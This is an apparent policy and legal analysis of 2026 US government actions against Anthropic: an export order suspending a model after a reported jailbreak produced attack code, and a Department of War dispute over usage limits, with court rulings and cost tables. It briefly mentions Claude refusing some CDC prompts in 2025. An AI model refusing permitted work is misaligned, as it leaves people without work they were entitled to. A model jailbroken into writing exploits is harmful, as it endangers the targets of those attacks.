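| Measure, for seven days | Cost to users | Remaining expected damage | Total | Total if 90% of the attacks would happen anyway |
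|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | $0 | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| Block one function | $35 million | $60 million | $95 million | $41 million |
| Verified users only | $105 million | $30 million | $135 million | $108 million |
| Full suspension | $210 million | $0 | $210 million | $210 million |

The last column shows the case where the same capability is already available elsewhere, so nine in ten attackers would use another model. It leaves out the $270 million of expected damage that no restriction on this model could prevent. Sending only a notice is the cheapest option in this case. Even if officials were certain that the technique was dangerous, a suspension would prevent only $100 million of expected damage at a cost of $210 million. This is why Anthropic's claim in June that weaker models could produce the same outputs mattered so much.

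A fast test can be worth more than the right choice of restriction. Suppose testers can check the ministry's claim within a day. Officials could block the function for that day, then suspend the model for the other six days only if the testers confirm the danger. The expected cost is about $68 million: $5 million for the block, about $9 million for the remaining risk on the first day, and $54 million for the 30% chance of a $180 million suspension.

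Real officials would have to guess most of these figures, and the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the harm from a suspension. A government might reasonably suspend a model at odds below 21% if it cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average outcome.

### The legal basis of the June order

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through published rules that specify which items need a licence for which destinations. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement by notifying the company. HSF Kramer calls this an informal tool and notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025 about exports to China. The letters suit emergencies because they take effect immediately, but other companies can't read them to learn what the government objects to.

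According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, the military-intelligence rule, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

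The order was new in treating remote access to a model as an export. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights. Fable 5 customers never receive the weights; they send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when it required a licence for remote access to Anthropic's models.

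There is a good practical argument for the government's reading. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need a model's weights if the model will write attack code on request, and the finished code does cross the border. The older opinions dealt with ordinary cloud software, which didn't write exploits. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau may have meant to control only this kind of output, not AI models in general. It also thinks the public record gives some factual basis for fears about foreign military intelligence. A worldwide restriction is harder to evade than one limited to China and Russia, since a Chinese unit could open an account through a company in Canada.

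The arguments against the reading are mostly about the law's text. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the Bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the Bureau can't do so already. That inference is fairly weak, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries and users, while the order covered every foreign national everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

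The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June raised a procedural objection. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they say the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip the process. They also asked whether other developers would get similar orders and whether the department would make a general rule with public comment. Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later testified that no interagency review was necessary.

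The government's case for controlling attack code seems plausible from the published arguments, but its case for controlling all use of a model by all foreigners seems weak. Mayer Brown points out that the Bureau could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know what concerns the Bureau.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

No court has ruled on any of this. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, as HSF Kramer notes, so the challenge came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, has employees in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claims that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion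 LegalTech sues US* (2026). It said that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive, TechSpot reports.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat of "arbitrary disruption". She was an advocate in the case, but she is right that the government remained free to use the same theory again after it ended.

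Legion might have struggled to get a ruling even if it had continued. Federal courts generally dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the decision in dispute. The D.C. Circuit (2007) did so after the State Department changed the decisions that the arms maker U.S. Ordnance was challenging on appeal, and it also vacated the lower court's opinion. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for them to decide, but Legion would have had to show that it could reasonably expect another such order.

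Courts also have limited power over export controls that are still in force. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets people ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary agency decision. A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes far beyond the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second argument to "a Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds. A judge could therefore think the evidence against Fable 5 was weak and still have no power to set the order aside.

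HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation. That is probably good advice for a single developer, since Fable 5 was back within 18 days. But if every developer follows it, no court will decide how far the power extends.

### The Department of War and Anthropic's limits

In the government's other large dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War thought the company's limits were too strict. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists as undisputed that the department asked in autumn 2025 to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

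On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes.

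Anthropic said its own testing showed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The department's reasons come mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument seems stronger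 than the memo's because it doesn't assume that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

The two bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic can't see the Department of War's prompts or enforce the bans technically. An earlier complaint from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was easier to resolve. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to change that. Unlike the department, the CDC agreed with Anthropic about what the model should do.

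### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions later that month, as Parloff recounts in Lawfare. The administration then removed the labels, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

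In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin went further and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that the designation exceeded the statute, which concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system. She pointed to Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, which said of the contract that "we are very close here", and to the government's continued work with Anthropic on Mythos.

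The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in the other case on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas read it as requiring no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its speech, had led to its exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought manipulation meant deliberate deception, and warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

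The different statutes explain part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the two courts also disagreed about retaliation and urgency, on largely the same facts. Lin saw no emergency, because the department controls when it deploys a new Claude model. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had to move quickly and could hear Anthropic's response afterwards. It also considered any failure to give earlier notice harmless, because Anthropic had since seen the evidence and responded unsuccessfully.

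On retaliation, Lin's account seems more convincing. When they announced the ban, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". The department was free to take its business elsewhere if it couldn't get the terms it wanted, as Lin accepted, but it is less clear why it also needed a label that stops its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The D.C. Circuit answered that a clean break spared the department the delay and expense of examining every possible use.

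Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the court's docket, lists the case as ongoing in November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018, a small sample. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the department can meanwhile keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in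 defence work.

### The June memorandum

The national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, sides with the Department of War on who should control a military model. Its key provision, quoted in Just Security, requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

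The ban on disabling a system may change little for Claude, because Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The rule on modifications could matter more. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous jailbreak in a military version of Claude, it might need official approval before supplying a fix. Requiring approval makes sense during an operation, but a slow approval would leave the model vulnerable.

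It is unclear whether a company "prevents use" of a model when it only forbids a use in a contract. The provision is about what a company can do, and a contractual ban doesn't physically stop anyone. But a department that wants "any lawful use" language would probably read the provision more broadly. HSF Kramer reports that the government has separately proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys as it sees fit.

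The memorandum instructs agencies, so it doesn't by itself require a company to sell without limits. A developer can still refuse the contract, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department could respond to a refusal by designating the developer a supply chain risk.

### What judges can decide

Courts are well suited to deciding whether a statute authorizes an official's action and whether the official followed the required steps. They can also examine motives, because a lawsuit can bring out documents a developer would otherwise never see. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. A similar case over Fable 5 might have revealed what the Commerce Department's testers had found before the June order.

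Courts are much less reliable on technical questions. Anthropic submitted detailed statements from its executives and the government offered no evidence against them, so Lin could settle whether the company had a hidden way to switch Claude off. If competent experts had disagreed, she would have had no easy way to tell who was right. The D.C. Circuit avoided the question by reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training anyway. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Opacity is a poor reason to exclude one supplier, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

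No statute defines adequate safeguards, so a judge asked to decide whether Fable 5's safeguards were adequate would have to invent a standard or defer to the department.

Secret evidence remains a problem in court, even though judges can read it in private. Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, which Lin followed, offer partial protection. Before labelling an organisation a security risk, the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it shows a specific need for urgency. If a similar rule had applied in June, officials would probably have had to show Amazon's report to Anthropic but could have withheld the NSA's review.

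Courts are also slow. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even on an accelerated schedule. In May, Judge Katsas said that AI three months later "will be totally different from the AI of today", quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

A judge can decide much faster whether an order should stay in force during the case, as Lin did within about three weeks. But that decision depends heavily on how the judge weighs the harm to each side. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the department's designation, partly because it thought the needs of a military at war outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The order against Fable 5 cut off hundreds of millions of users, so a judge might have weighed the harms differently.

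### Court-appointed experts

Federal judges can appoint their own experts, whom both sides may question. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to assess whether the implants caused disease. They reported in 1998 that the evidence didn't support a link. Their report carried weight partly because neither side had hired them, but two years is far too long for a dispute over a jailbreak.

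An expert could answer a narrow question much faster. In June, a judge could have asked an expert with a security clearance to try Amazon's technique on harder targets and read the NSA's review. That work might have taken a few days. The judge should choose someone with no ties to either side, perhaps from a standing roster like the one suggested for expert panels.

Experts would help most at an early hearing on whether to suspend an order, where the judge has to estimate the harm from suspending it and from leaving it in place. They would help less in a final ruling, because courts reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the evidence the agency had at the time. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a judge might lack the power to cancel the order even after learning from an expert that the technique was harmless. Congress could change that by allowing ordinary court review of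 any export order that takes a commercial AI model offline for more than a few days.
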